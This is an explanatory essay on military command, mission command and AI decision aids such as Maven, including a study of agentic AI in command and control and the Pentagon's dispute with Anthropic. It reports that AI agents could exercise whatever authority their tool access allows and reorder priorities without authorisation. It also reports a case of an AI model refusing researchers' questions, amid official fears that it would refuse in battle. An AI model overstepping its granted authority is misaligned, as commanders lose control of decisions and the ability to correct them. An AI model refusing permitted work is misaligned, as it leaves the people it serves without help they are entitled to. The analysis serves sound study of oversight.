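# AI decision aids and the military chain of command: can decisions be distributed without weakening accountability?

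## What is a single chain of command, and what does mission command change?

Armed forces put each unit under one commander, who gives it orders and answers to a superior for what it does. That superior answers to another, and so on up to the head of the armed forces and the government. Orders pass down this line, which is called the chain of command. Headquarters now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift reports, propose targets and draft plans, so software does part of the work of deciding, but nobody can demote it or put it on trial. Whether armed forces can use such tools to spread decisions more widely and still know who answers for each decision depends on how command divides authority and blame.

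### Why each unit has one commander

Unity of command is the rule that a unit answers to one commander for a given task. Its most obvious use is to keep orders consistent. If two officers of equal standing could both direct a battalion, one might order it to advance and the other to hold, and it would have to stop until they settled the matter. In *AJP-01*, NATO's senior doctrine publication, unity of effort (using every available means toward a common goal) comes first among the principles of operations, and unity of command is the main way for military forces to achieve it. A NATO commander has no authority over an aid agency working in the same area. Without that authority, NATO concedes, the most anyone can get may be a "harmonization of effort", which depends on goodwill, common planning and respect for each other's autonomy.

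A single commander also decides quickly. Commanders almost never have all the information they would like, so somebody has to judge when they have enough to act. A committee may weigh the options better, but its members have to agree on when to stop deliberating. NATO advises that acting early is often less risky than waiting, because waiting also gives the opponent time.

A single chain of command also identifies one person to answer for an operation afterwards. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) places the authority to command in an individual, never in an institution or a group. That individual is accountable for what happens in the unit regardless of personal knowledge, contribution or fault. The manual's example is a 2017 raid by US forces in Yemen, in which one serviceman died, an aircraft was lost and there were between four and twelve civilian casualties. General Joseph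 Votel, who headed United States Central Command, the headquarters for the region, told a Senate committee that he was responsible for the mission and accepted responsibility for the losses.

The law establishes the chain of command one level at a time. In Australia, the Defence Act 1903 gives command of the whole force to one officer, the Chief of the Defence Force. The Chief assigns parts of that authority by letter to the heads of the services and of joint commands, who can select and appoint the commanders below them.

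### What a commander can hand down

The two terms in "command and control" have different meanings. Command, in the Australian definition, is the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Control is narrower. It is authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of organisations not normally under the commander's command, and it includes responsibility for carrying out orders. For example, a helicopter squadron may fly a mission under one officer's control while remaining under another's command.

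Control is the day-to-day process of making sure that decisions take effect. It involves giving direction, getting feedback and comparing what is happening with the plan. Much of this concerns movement rates, fuel and ammunition, which is why the Australian Defence Force treats control as more of a science and command as an art. Staff officers help the commander exercise control by gathering information, planning and writing orders, but they do not themselves command.

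Command has five elements in the Australian scheme: a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. Responsibility is the expectation that someone will do a duty to an accepted standard. Authority is the right and power to judge, act or command. Accountability is "the acceptance of the outcomes of action or inaction", which is a slightly weak definition because a person can accept an outcome without having to answer to anyone. In the fuller sense, accountability requires one person to explain a decision and another who can judge the explanation and impose a sanction. The Australian Defence Force does provide for commanders to be judged and sanctioned in this way. Possible sanctions range from removal from command, through court martial and dismissal, to trial in an Australian or international court, though criminal liability has its own, narrower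 tests.

Authority, responsibility and accountability depend on one another. An officer who had no power to send anyone to guard a bridge can hardly be responsible for its loss. And calling the officer responsible means very little if nobody will ever ask them to explain the loss.

A commander can delegate authority to a subordinate commander or a member of the staff, who then decides and acts in the commander's name within a set area. The commander may also delegate responsibility for particular tasks, but keeps overall responsibility for the mission and remains accountable for the result. Delegation therefore makes a second person accountable as well.

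That is uncomfortable for the person at the top, who will answer for other people's choices, and it explains why the Australian Defence Force ties delegation so closely to checking. It calls "set and forget" a fundamental error and wants commanders to "set, follow, check, support and adapt". It also asks them to work out who owns a risk before they accept it, and to pass it up or down the chain if it belongs at another level. A commander who keeps a risk that belongs lower down tells subordinates that they are not trustworthy, and they grow timid.

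*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes centralised and decentralised forces in terms of decision rights, meaning who may settle which question. A centralised force gives those rights to one person or a few, a decentralised force spreads them, and most real forces combine the two. Because delegating authority does not transfer accountability, a force can spread its decision rights quite widely and still have a single chain of command. Mission command is the best-known attempt to do this.

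### Mission command and its opposite

A commander can respond to the uncertainty of war in two ways. One is to try to reduce it by collecting as much information as possible, planning in detail, and prescribing how each subordinate should do the task. This is called detailed command, or "prescriptive command" in the Australian manual. Information goes up to the top commanders, who hold the authority to decide, and their orders pass back down. The process is slow, and it works badly when the situation changes fast or a radio link fails, because subordinates wait for new orders.

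The other response is to need less certainty. The superior states the purpose and the result wanted, and subordinates choose how to reach it. The current edition of NATO's AJP-01, Edition F of December 2022, describes mission command as the alliance's command philosophy, which "involves centralized intent and decentralized execution". This philosophy is based on what NATO calls empowered leadership, which means that the people best placed to make a decision should make it and should seize opportunities. Commanders keep their control over subordinates to the minimum that the mission and the subordinates' experience allow, "while retaining responsibility for their actions".

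"Mission command" translates the German *Auftragstaktik*. The Australian Defence Force traces the idea to the Prussian Army's study of Napoleon's victories, particularly at Austerlitz in 1805 and over Prussia itself at Jena in 1806. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes it to nineteenth-century technology, which had made battles too spread out and too fast for a central commander to control. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) also attributes it to technology, in this case the limited communications of the time. If that is right, part of the original case for delegating weakens as communications improve.

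Mission command depends first on trust, not just on leaving people alone. Under NATO's approach, the more a commander trusts a subordinate, the more the subordinate may decide, including where to put the main effort and what risks to run. The commander also has to tolerate a reasonable number of honest mistakes, because subordinates who expect punishment for each one will stop using their initiative.

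Shared understanding comes from common training and doctrine, and a lot of discussion. Subordinates are supposed to brief their plans back to the commander. The Australian Defence Force warns that if they don't, the commander follows an imaginary battle instead of the one the subordinate is fighting.

Both need the commander's intent to refer to when the plan collapses. This is a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, to which Australian commanders add an outline of the method. The Australian Defence Force wants commanders to write it themselves, keep it to a few brief paragraphs and deliver it face to face where they can, so that people remember it without consulting the written order.

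Disciplined initiative, the condition that outsiders most easily mistake for licence, requires a subordinate to follow the plan for as long as it fits. When it no longer fits, the subordinate has a duty to act, but must consider whether the action serves the higher commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. The subordinate reports and recommends first if there is time, and otherwise acts and reports as soon as possible. In the Australian view, neglecting an opportunity deserves harsher censure than an honest misjudgement in taking one.

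*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* fairly criticises the phrase "decentralised execution". It argues that mission command is "a rather empty concept" if a headquarters delegates only the execution, since even the Russian approach, its standard example of detailed command, leaves execution to subordinates, as any command system must. Variants such as "centralised planning and decentralised execution" concede still more to central control. The article recommends centralising the intent and as little else as possible.

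The complaint applies to NATO's slogan, but much less to the text beneath it. In that text, decentralised execution includes subordinates deciding how best to act on the intent, and superiors specify the method only where political, legal or military restraints require it for coordination. Still, a commander who wants to make all the decisions and have subordinates only carry them out could quote the slogan in support.

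Mission command is not always the better choice. Hill and Niemi of the US Army War College object to treating it as the starting point, because it is only one way to decide how centralized control should be. They argue for more central control when strategic risk is high, problems are complex, learning is costly and the total number of operations is small. Control should be delegated further when forces need to adapt, decisions must be fast, reports cannot convey local detail, communications are poor or many operations are under way at once.

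The Australian Defence Force moved to a similar position in 2024, when it replaced mission command as its single concept with a spectrum that runs from mission command to detailed command. It still favours mission command but expects tighter control in some cases, such as offensive cyber operations and situations where a miscalculation could be calamitous. It uses as a case study the capture of the French village of Hamel in 1918 by an Australian corps under Lieutenant General John Monash. Monash wanted tanks to lead the attack, but his subordinates preferred infantry behind a rolling artillery barrage. He gave way because he thought that either plan would work and that they would fight harder for their own. Once the fighting began, he insisted on one plan and one set of orders. The corps overcame the German positions within 93 minutes.

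### A river crossing at three levels

A hypothetical case shows who makes decisions and who answers for them. It involves a brigade of a few thousand soldiers, a battalion of several hundred within that brigade, and a company of about a hundred within that battalion.

In the evening, the brigade commander learns that enemy armour is heading for a river. A neighbouring brigade will move past the same stretch at first light with its flank exposed. She orders the battalion to deny the enemy the crossing by dawn and explains why. She also requires that the waterworks beside the bridge survive, because the town depends on it, but she leaves the battalion to decide how to do the job.

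The battalion commander could blow up the bridge, mine the road to it or defend it. Blowing it up would endanger the waterworks, so he sends a company with anti-tank weapons to hold the near bank and aims his mortars at the far bank. He briefs this plan back to the brigade commander, who accepts it.

The company commander's scouts report that a dry summer has lowered the water at a ford a kilometre downstream, and that enemy vehicles are gathering opposite. She cannot reach the battalion by radio. Her orders concern the bridge, but their purpose is to keep enemy vehicles off the near bank, and the vehicles are about to cross at the ford. The mortars cannot support her there until someone re-aims them, but she judges that the move is still worth making. She leaves a platoon at the bridge, takes the rest of the company to the ford and sends a runner to tell the battalion. Under detailed command,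 she would have stayed at the bridge and waited for new orders, and the enemy could have crossed at the ford even though she had followed her instructions exactly.

| Commander | Decides | Answers for | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | To split the company and defend the ford | That change of plan, its execution and the conduct of the company's soldiers | Battalion commander |
| Battalion | To hold the bridge instead of destroying it | Denial of the crossing, the method, and the company's actions, including the change he did not know about | Brigade commander |
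| Brigade | To close the crossing by dawn, and for what purpose | The outcome for the neighbouring brigade, the clarity of the intent, the resources for the task, and the actions of both levels below | Division commander |

Suppose the enemy gets across at the ford anyway. The company commander has to explain why she moved, but if she acted in good faith and within the intent, a sensible superior will treat an error as something to learn from. The battalion commander has to explain why nobody had looked at the ford earlier. The brigade commander cannot excuse herself by saying she gave the job to the battalion. Each commander answers for their own choices and for the levels beneath them, so the blame is not divided equally among the three.

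All three also relied on information from others: a scout's report, a map that showed the ford as too deep, and a staff officer's estimate of where the armour was going.

An AI decision aid is software that uses AI to inform, rank, recommend or draft military decisions that a person formally makes. Some writers call it an AI decision support system. These aids range from programs that only merge sensor data into a picture of the situation to programs that propose targets or courses of action, the alternative plans a staff presents to its commander. Hepworth and colleagues count the first kind as AI even though it recommends nothing.

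## What do AI decision aids do inside a headquarters?

In the river crossing, a staff officer estimated where the enemy armour was going. An American officer could now make that estimate in the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that the US government owns and the software company Palantir develops. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 and used AI to analyse drone video. Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) that a five-year contract extended the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as space. NATO bought its own version in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations.

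Maven spread faster after the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026. A senior Pentagon official told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves.

Generative AI, which writes text and answers questions, has spread even more widely. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, reached 1.5 million users in six months. With that many users, much of the use must be ordinary office work, so we can't tell from this figure how many people use chatbots to plan operations.

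### From sensor data to a signed order

Getting from a satellite image to an order takes roughly six steps. At each one, software now produces something that staff officers used to produce.

| Step | What the software produces | What staff used to do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusing data | One picture built from many sources | Collect reports from separate systems and plot them | Choose the sources and settle contradictions |
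| Detecting objects | Marks on images where a vehicle may be | Search the images by eye | Confirm or reject the marks |
| Nominating and ranking targets | A list with priorities and suggested weapons | Build the list in meetings | Check identity and legality, and approve strikes |
| Generating courses of action | Several outline plans | Devise and compare plans | Amend, choose or reject a plan |
| Drafting orders | Routes, supporting tasks and text | Write the order and its annexes | Set the intent, check the order and sign it |
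| Monitoring execution | Updates and alerts | Compare incoming reports with the plan | Decide whether to change the plan |

Maven combines drone video and satellite imagery with intelligence reports, troop records and supply data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). The Marine Corps now files situation reports through a Maven application instead of manually. Officials also say the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Reading that much would take 12,000 people at 500 pages a day each. No headquarters has that many readers, so the software has to determine which pages an officer sees.

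Palantir has demonstrated how a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help an analyst identify an enemy unit. In one demonstration described in NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, an analyst receives an alert about unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery and asks what unit it might be. The chatbot answers that the equipment fits an armoured battalion, and the analyst can send a drone for a closer look. The demonstration is a sales tool and does not prove that any headquarters works this way in the field.

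An analyst can reject a false mark on an image, but when the software misses a vehicle, there is no mark to check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A model trained to find tanks in a desert may do badly in a snowy forest, and the officers relying on it may not notice.

Maven most obviously reduces coordination at the ranking step. Watson's *Killen mit KI* describes a 2026 presentation in which Stanley turned a detection into a target with three mouse clicks, then compared possible responses and selected a weapon on the same platform. Stanley said this had once taken hours because several offices had to coordinate. Watson objects that it also removes the safeguard of having several people look at a target. That objection is much stronger if the offices used to check each other's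 work than if they only retyped it.

Pentagon officials report that Maven helped the military strike more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the war, and 13,000 in 38 days. The 38-day total averages about one target every four minutes, but many teams worked at the same time, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has claimed that US forces carried out more than twice as many strikes a day with significantly fewer analysts, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. Palantir supplies Maven, and the claim doesn't include the number of analysts. None of these figures measures how often Maven identified an object correctly. Accuracy scores and staff savings from its early trials describe older software and smaller operations, so they don't show how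 accurate it was in Iran.

In Palantir's demonstration, the analyst next asks for courses of action. The chatbot lists an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team, and the analyst sends the options to a commander. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate whether the artillery will reach the ford, but it has a much weaker basis for predicting whether the enemy will cross there. A large language model may also produce a wrong answer in confident language, with made-up reasons, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking.

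Once the commander chooses a course of action, the software generates routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications. A language model can then draft the order. The commander who signs it is responsible for everything in it, including routes she has not traced on the map herself, just as she was when a staff officer drew them.

Monitoring starts before the operation, when American planners identify decision points, the moments at which they expect the commander to make a key decision about a particular course of action. They put these into a decision support matrix, essentially a spreadsheet that pairs possible events with prepared responses. During the operation, a person or a piece of software has to recognise that an event has happened, which can be hard because reports arrive from all directions and the enemy may be trying to deceive. If software raises the alert,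 it has helped to determine that a decision is due.

### Decision rights before the approval

E-International Relations (2022) uses decision points to argue that military decisions are "process outputs" rather than single moments. The article compares the process to a recipe, where using chilli powder instead of nutmeg changes the taste of the dinner no matter who eats it. A person with full control over the final approval may still be choosing from options that an earlier step has shaped.

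Suppose that Maven lists 40 possible targets and a brigade has enough ammunition for ten. The commander carefully examines the first ten, finds them lawful and useful, and approves them. If nobody reads further down, the ranking determines that the other 30 will not be struck, including one that she might have put first. An aid also narrows the commander's choice when it selects which sources to search or drops courses of action that score badly. Decision rights include settling what information and which options reach the commander, so each of these aids holds some of those rights.

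Staff officers have always filtered options too. A planner who presents three courses of action has usually discarded several others, and no commander could work without this. But the commander can ask the planner what she left out and why, and the planner answers to a superior and has a career at stake. With software, the commander can get that answer only if someone has built in a way to provide it, and the person who could explain the ranking may work for a company on another continent.

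### How authority can move unnoticed

When an aid waits for an officer's question, it is easy to see what started its work. An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction between them, so an officer need not prompt each one. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and it promised rigorous testing.

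In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine how much confidence such testing can justify. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, interviewed about a dozen experts and worked through five hypothetical scenarios. They describe a command arrangement in terms of who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. They say AI agents change all three at once, "often without an explicit organizational decision to do so".

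In one scenario, a system maintains a naval task group's shared picture. It estimates where the picture has gaps and queries the radars, aircraft and submarines most likely to fill them. The system therefore determines where the group looks, although nobody has put it in charge of reconnaissance. The group also relies mainly on the system's own estimate of the gaps to judge whether the picture is complete.

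Another system proposes how to reassign units across a theatre. It suggests moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and removing the main attack's screening unit an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test could treat both as the same action, a reassignment, and check only one. Richard and colleagues point out that the system exercises whatever authority its tools make possible, whether or not a commander has authorised it. An engineer who sets access permissions may therefore be setting the limits of military authority in practice.

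In the scenario closest to mission command, a system reorders priorities at several levels of command as the situation changes. It may do so because new intelligence has arrived, as intended, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The commander sees the same new list in either case, and the levels below receive new tasks as a result of the change. By contrast, the company commander at the ford reported her change of plan, so her superior could question her reasons.

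Agents can also remove a check by replacing the conversations between staff officers in which it happened. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system that assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three separate agents and then combines their results. The results may each be sound but assume different positions and timings for the same troops. Staff officers would have had to talk to each other to combine the plans, and might have noticed the conflict.

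Finally, authority can shift to the system through the approval process. A system that continuously proposes new tasks determines how many items an officer must review, and it produces most of them when the officer is busiest. If the officer approves almost everything, the system in effect makes the decisions. A high approval rate does not show whether this has happened, because the rate rises both when the recommendations improve and when officers stop examining them. Richard and colleagues therefore want forces to record which recommendations officers reject, and why.

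The scenarios are illustrations, and the study did not test any system in a headquarters. They show several ways authority could move without anyone ordering it, but not how often this has happened. Classified programmes may already guard against some of these. The naval and reassignment cases are still fairly convincing because they require only an agent that does its job with the access it has.

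### Who shapes a recommendation from outside

Some of the people who influence what a commander sees are outside her command. The Pentagon owns the data in Maven, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, but many separate organisations collect it and keep it current. If an intelligence agency's images of a town are two years old, a brigade commander cannot order the agency to take new ones. An outdated image can pass through every later step without anyone making a new error. Watson reports that an initial inquiry suggested outdated photographs led to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

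Developers choose the training data and the screen layout. They also influence the confidence threshold, the score at which the software marks a shape as a possible vehicle. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed vehicles but increases the number of false marks. Choosing the threshold is therefore partly a military judgement about which mistake is worse, though it may look like a technical decision.

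Suppliers operate and update the software, and their terms of use can restrict what a customer does with it. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, told the BBC, "This is not our role to decide life or death." He is right that a company does not approve strikes, but a company that helps to rank targets affects which strikes reach a commander for approval.

Customers can take back some of this influence by running AI systems on their own servers. The defence company Helsing launched a European rival to Maven in November 2026 that runs hundreds of AI agents this way, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*. Owning the servers makes it harder for a supplier to change or withdraw a system, though it does not change how the supplier trained the models. Nichols wants military units to control the models themselves and commanders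 to take responsibility for every risk, because giving an agent an order does not make the agent answerable. His practical evidence comes from agents he runs at home as a hobby, so the proposal still needs a military test.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over one supplier's terms of use reached the courts in 2026. Palantir had integrated Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models, into software for US defence and intelligence agencies. According to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, and six months later insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

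The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Defence contractors could no longer use its products in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American forces and civilians. It also called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress.

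The Pentagon held that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that officials also feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a battle. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms.

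Commanders and elected officials are accountable for a military operation and Anthropic is not, which is a reason to let them decide what is permissible. But a commander can hardly answer properly for a weapon that fails in ways she cannot foresee, and a supplier may know more than she does about where its model fails.

The two sides disagree about what the restrictions were. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A ban on battlefield management would rule out much of what Maven does, whereas a ban on lethal autonomous warfare would allow decision aids whose recommendations a person approves. The two accounts may describe different stages of the negotiations. In any case, the Pentagon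 was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran in March, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won in one court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one supply risk designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier, but found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

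On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority read the law behind this designation as requiring no hostile motive, so it did not need to dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had none. The dissenting judge thought that both laws required one. Anthropic objects that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor, and any company that trains and updates a model does have the kind of influence the court described.

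On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. While the ruling stands, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from Google, xAI and six other companies in its classified systems.

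## Does AI move decisions up or down the hierarchy?

Whichever vendor supplies the software, an armed force still has to decide which commanders see the results. At the river crossing, the company commander moved to meet the enemy vehicles at the ford without waiting for orders. If the battalion commander had been watching the far bank through a drone, with software marking every vehicle, he might have seen the danger first and ordered one of her platoons to the ford himself. If the drone and software had belonged to her company instead, she might have learned about the vehicles an hour earlier and moved sooner, still without waiting for orders.

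AI can move decisions up or down the hierarchy. A fuller picture at the top lets senior commanders direct small units, and readily available analysis at the bottom lets small units decide without waiting for a headquarters. *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* (Fazekas 2023) argues that faster decisions will require more autonomy for subordinates, but that the detail reaching senior commanders will also tempt them to bypass the chain of command. Fazekas had no unclassified systems to test, so he drew these predictions from earlier literature. Most of the other arguments in this debate also rest on earlier literature rather than tests.

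### The view from the command vehicle

The worry that senior commanders will take over their subordinates' decisions is older than today's AI. In the 1990s the US Army planned to link its vehicles and headquarters digitally, under the name Force XXI. In *Force XXI and the Death of Auftragstaktik*, published in the army magazine ARMOR, Bateman (1996) warned that the network might remove the main reason for mission command. Armies delegated because the commander at the front usually knew more about the situation than anyone behind him. A senior officer who wanted to influence the battle had to go forward and look. With enough sensors and screens, he might see more from the rear.

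Bateman, then a captain, imagined a battalion moving into contact with the enemy. Its commander sits in a vehicle with three large screens. One of his company commanders stands in a tank hatch with a 12-inch screen, which mud or sunlight can make unreadable. A drone detects the heat of enemy tank engines close to one of the company's platoons. The battalion commander radios orders directly to the platoon leader, who obeys because he has no time to check with his company commander, who is miles away.

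The intervention saves the platoon, and few people would say the battalion commander should have kept quiet. But the company commander is still accountable for the platoon, which is now carrying out an order he did not give. If this becomes routine, he has little left to decide. Bateman feared that the network would devalue at least one level of command and weaken how the army develops its leaders.

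In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) extend the argument to AI. They use US Air Force colonel John Boyd's OODA loop, which divides decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They expect machines to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while deciding becomes more centralised. In a very fast conflict, political leaders and top headquarters may believe that only they can react in time. A commander who once coached subordinates could start moving them like chess pieces. The levels of command in between might lose their role, and so might the staff if leaders treat the software as an oracle and stop consulting experienced officers.

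Simonetti and Tripodi also give two observed cases. In 2003 the entire chain of command could watch the US 1st Marine Division advance through Iraq. Senior commanders could have used the network to control the division in detail, but they chose to leave it its autonomy, so decisions did not move up with the information. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often had to approve targets even when a squad or platoon carried out the operation.

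Neither case involved the decision aids that headquarters use now. The network may not have been the main cause in Afghanistan. A strike that kills civilians can do great political damage, which gives a senior commander a reason to keep the power to approve strikes whether or not he has a live picture.

Other accounts of those wars also describe decisions moving up the hierarchy. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* says that colonels now make targeting decisions that captains should make. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*, layers of people and technology in Iraq and Afghanistan competed for the smallest pieces of information, and something like mission command survived only when communications failed or subordinates ignored their superiors. Both are opinion pieces, and neither counts how many decisions moved.

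*The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) traces the US Army's revival of mission command doctrine after 2012 to Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control could not keep up. But The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) found that the army had yet to embrace mission command fully, partly because it favoured technology and efficiency, and partly because higher headquarters could see the battlefield increasingly well.

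### Analysis at the front

Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, and Kwon, a US Army general, think AI can strengthen mission command. They imagine an infantry company in the Indo-Pacific in 2028. Its commander uses data from small drones and satellites, and a model that predicts how the terrain will affect the fight, to quickly pick the ground that will protect the flank. Algorithms suggest where to engage the enemy, and the platoon leaders refine these suggestions and give their own orders.

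Jensen and Kwon also suggest that a soldier could give the commander's intent to a group of autonomous machines. The soldier would state the objective, the wider purpose and any limits, and the algorithm would estimate the chance of success with the forces available. This works only if the algorithm interprets the words as the soldier does. Officers build a shared understanding of such language through map exercises, wargames and the study of past battles. Jensen and Kwon therefore want the US Army to record how its leaders make decisions in training and use those records to refine the algorithms. They also want every soldier to learn how AI uses data and how an enemy might manipulate it.

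Jensen and Kwon describe a company commander with excellent information, but they don't describe what the brigade commander sees. The satellites that inform the company would probably inform the brigade too, which would bring back Bateman's problem. Jensen and Kwon also summarise mission-type orders as "centralized planning, decentralized execution". If the brigade has already made the plan, better analysis in the company may only help it carry out the brigade's decisions.

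Gosselin-Malo (2023) reports in *Top air force officials ponder new leadership styles as AI takes root* that several air force leaders also expect decisions to move down the hierarchy. At a conference in Dubai, an Emirati general said top-down decision-making was poorly suited to fast-moving information, and an Australian air vice marshal predicted more delegation where units lose their connections. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, was less sure that AI would always shorten the chain of command. He said commanders might sometimes use it to slow decisions down and think more strategically.

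In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) argues that the spread of AI makes human judgement more important at every level of command, including the lowest. A decision by a small unit can have strategic consequences, for example when an attack on the wrong target escalates a crisis. The US Marine general Charles Krulak coined the term "strategic corporal" for a junior leader in this position. Johnson says such leaders will now also have to judge whether an algorithm's prediction is reliable and whether acting on it is ethical. He thinks the burden will probably be too great for them.

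The opposite danger is the "tactical general", who uses the same technology to run small fights from far away. Johnson objects that junior officers under such a general get little practice solving hard problems, and then have to solve them alone when the enemy cuts communications. Automation could therefore increase the need for good junior leaders while making it harder to train them.

Moving every decision to one level would not remove the risk of accidents. Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes another. Faults in complex systems are better handled by people on the spot, because nobody at the centre can foresee them all, but tight coupling calls for central control, because separate local fixes may clash or come too late. An army that connects many algorithms across its headquarters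 and units may face both problems.

Johnson's argument, published in July 2022, is theoretical and covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. General-purpose models have since become far more capable, so his claims about how badly algorithms handle unfamiliar situations need fresh testing. His point about practice does not depend on weak software, because junior officers may have to work out plans alone less often as the recommendations improve.

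### Giving each level different information

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want detailed data to flow up from the field and short, selected guidance to flow down. They reject the idea that everyone should see everything, citing research on information overload which found that people's decisions improve with more information up to a point, then get worse.

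Software would prepare information for commanders in two stages. It would first condense video, reports and other raw data into databases that link people, places and equipment. It would then distil those databases into what a particular commander needs. In one system that Matei and Reed describe, commanders and their staff name three to five critical questions, and the software alerts them when new data bear on one of them. A battalion commander might receive one message that the main supply route is blocked, with a recommended alternative, instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges.

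The shorter message would help a tired officer, and it could get through a radio link too weak for the 40 reports. But someone has to decide in advance what is relevant. The company commander at the river had orders to hold a bridge. A filter built around those orders might have left out the low water at a ford a kilometre away, because nobody had yet thought of the ford as important. Subordinates need some information from outside the plan to notice that it no longer fits the situation.

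The arrangement also gives senior leaders the fullest picture. Matei and Reed acknowledge that this can tempt those leaders to micromanage tactical decisions, and they say they want to avoid it, but they propose no rule to stop it. Their measures wouldn't detect it either. They suggest tracking how much data arrives, how quickly software processes it, how long the path from detection to action takes, and how often commanders adopt recommendations. All four could improve while decisions moved from captains to generals. They also cite a US Military Academy simulation by engineering students, in which decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. The result doesn't show which level of command made the decision.

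*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that a force should keep moving along a continuum between centralised and decentralised command. It places each operation on three scales, for degree of centralisation, level of command and type of AI. The opening of a joint campaign might sit near the centralised end, with large language models in the top headquarters combining intelligence. A special operation deep in enemy territory might sit near the decentralised end, with small programs running on the team's own equipment. Commanders could temporarily take back control to coordinate a major attack, then delegate again.

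The continuum describes real operations better than a single rule would, but it doesn't predict much, since almost any arrangement fits somewhere on its three scales. Hill and Niemi complain that mission command doesn't give officers the tools to work out where control should lie, and the continuum has the same weakness unless someone adds criteria for moving along it.

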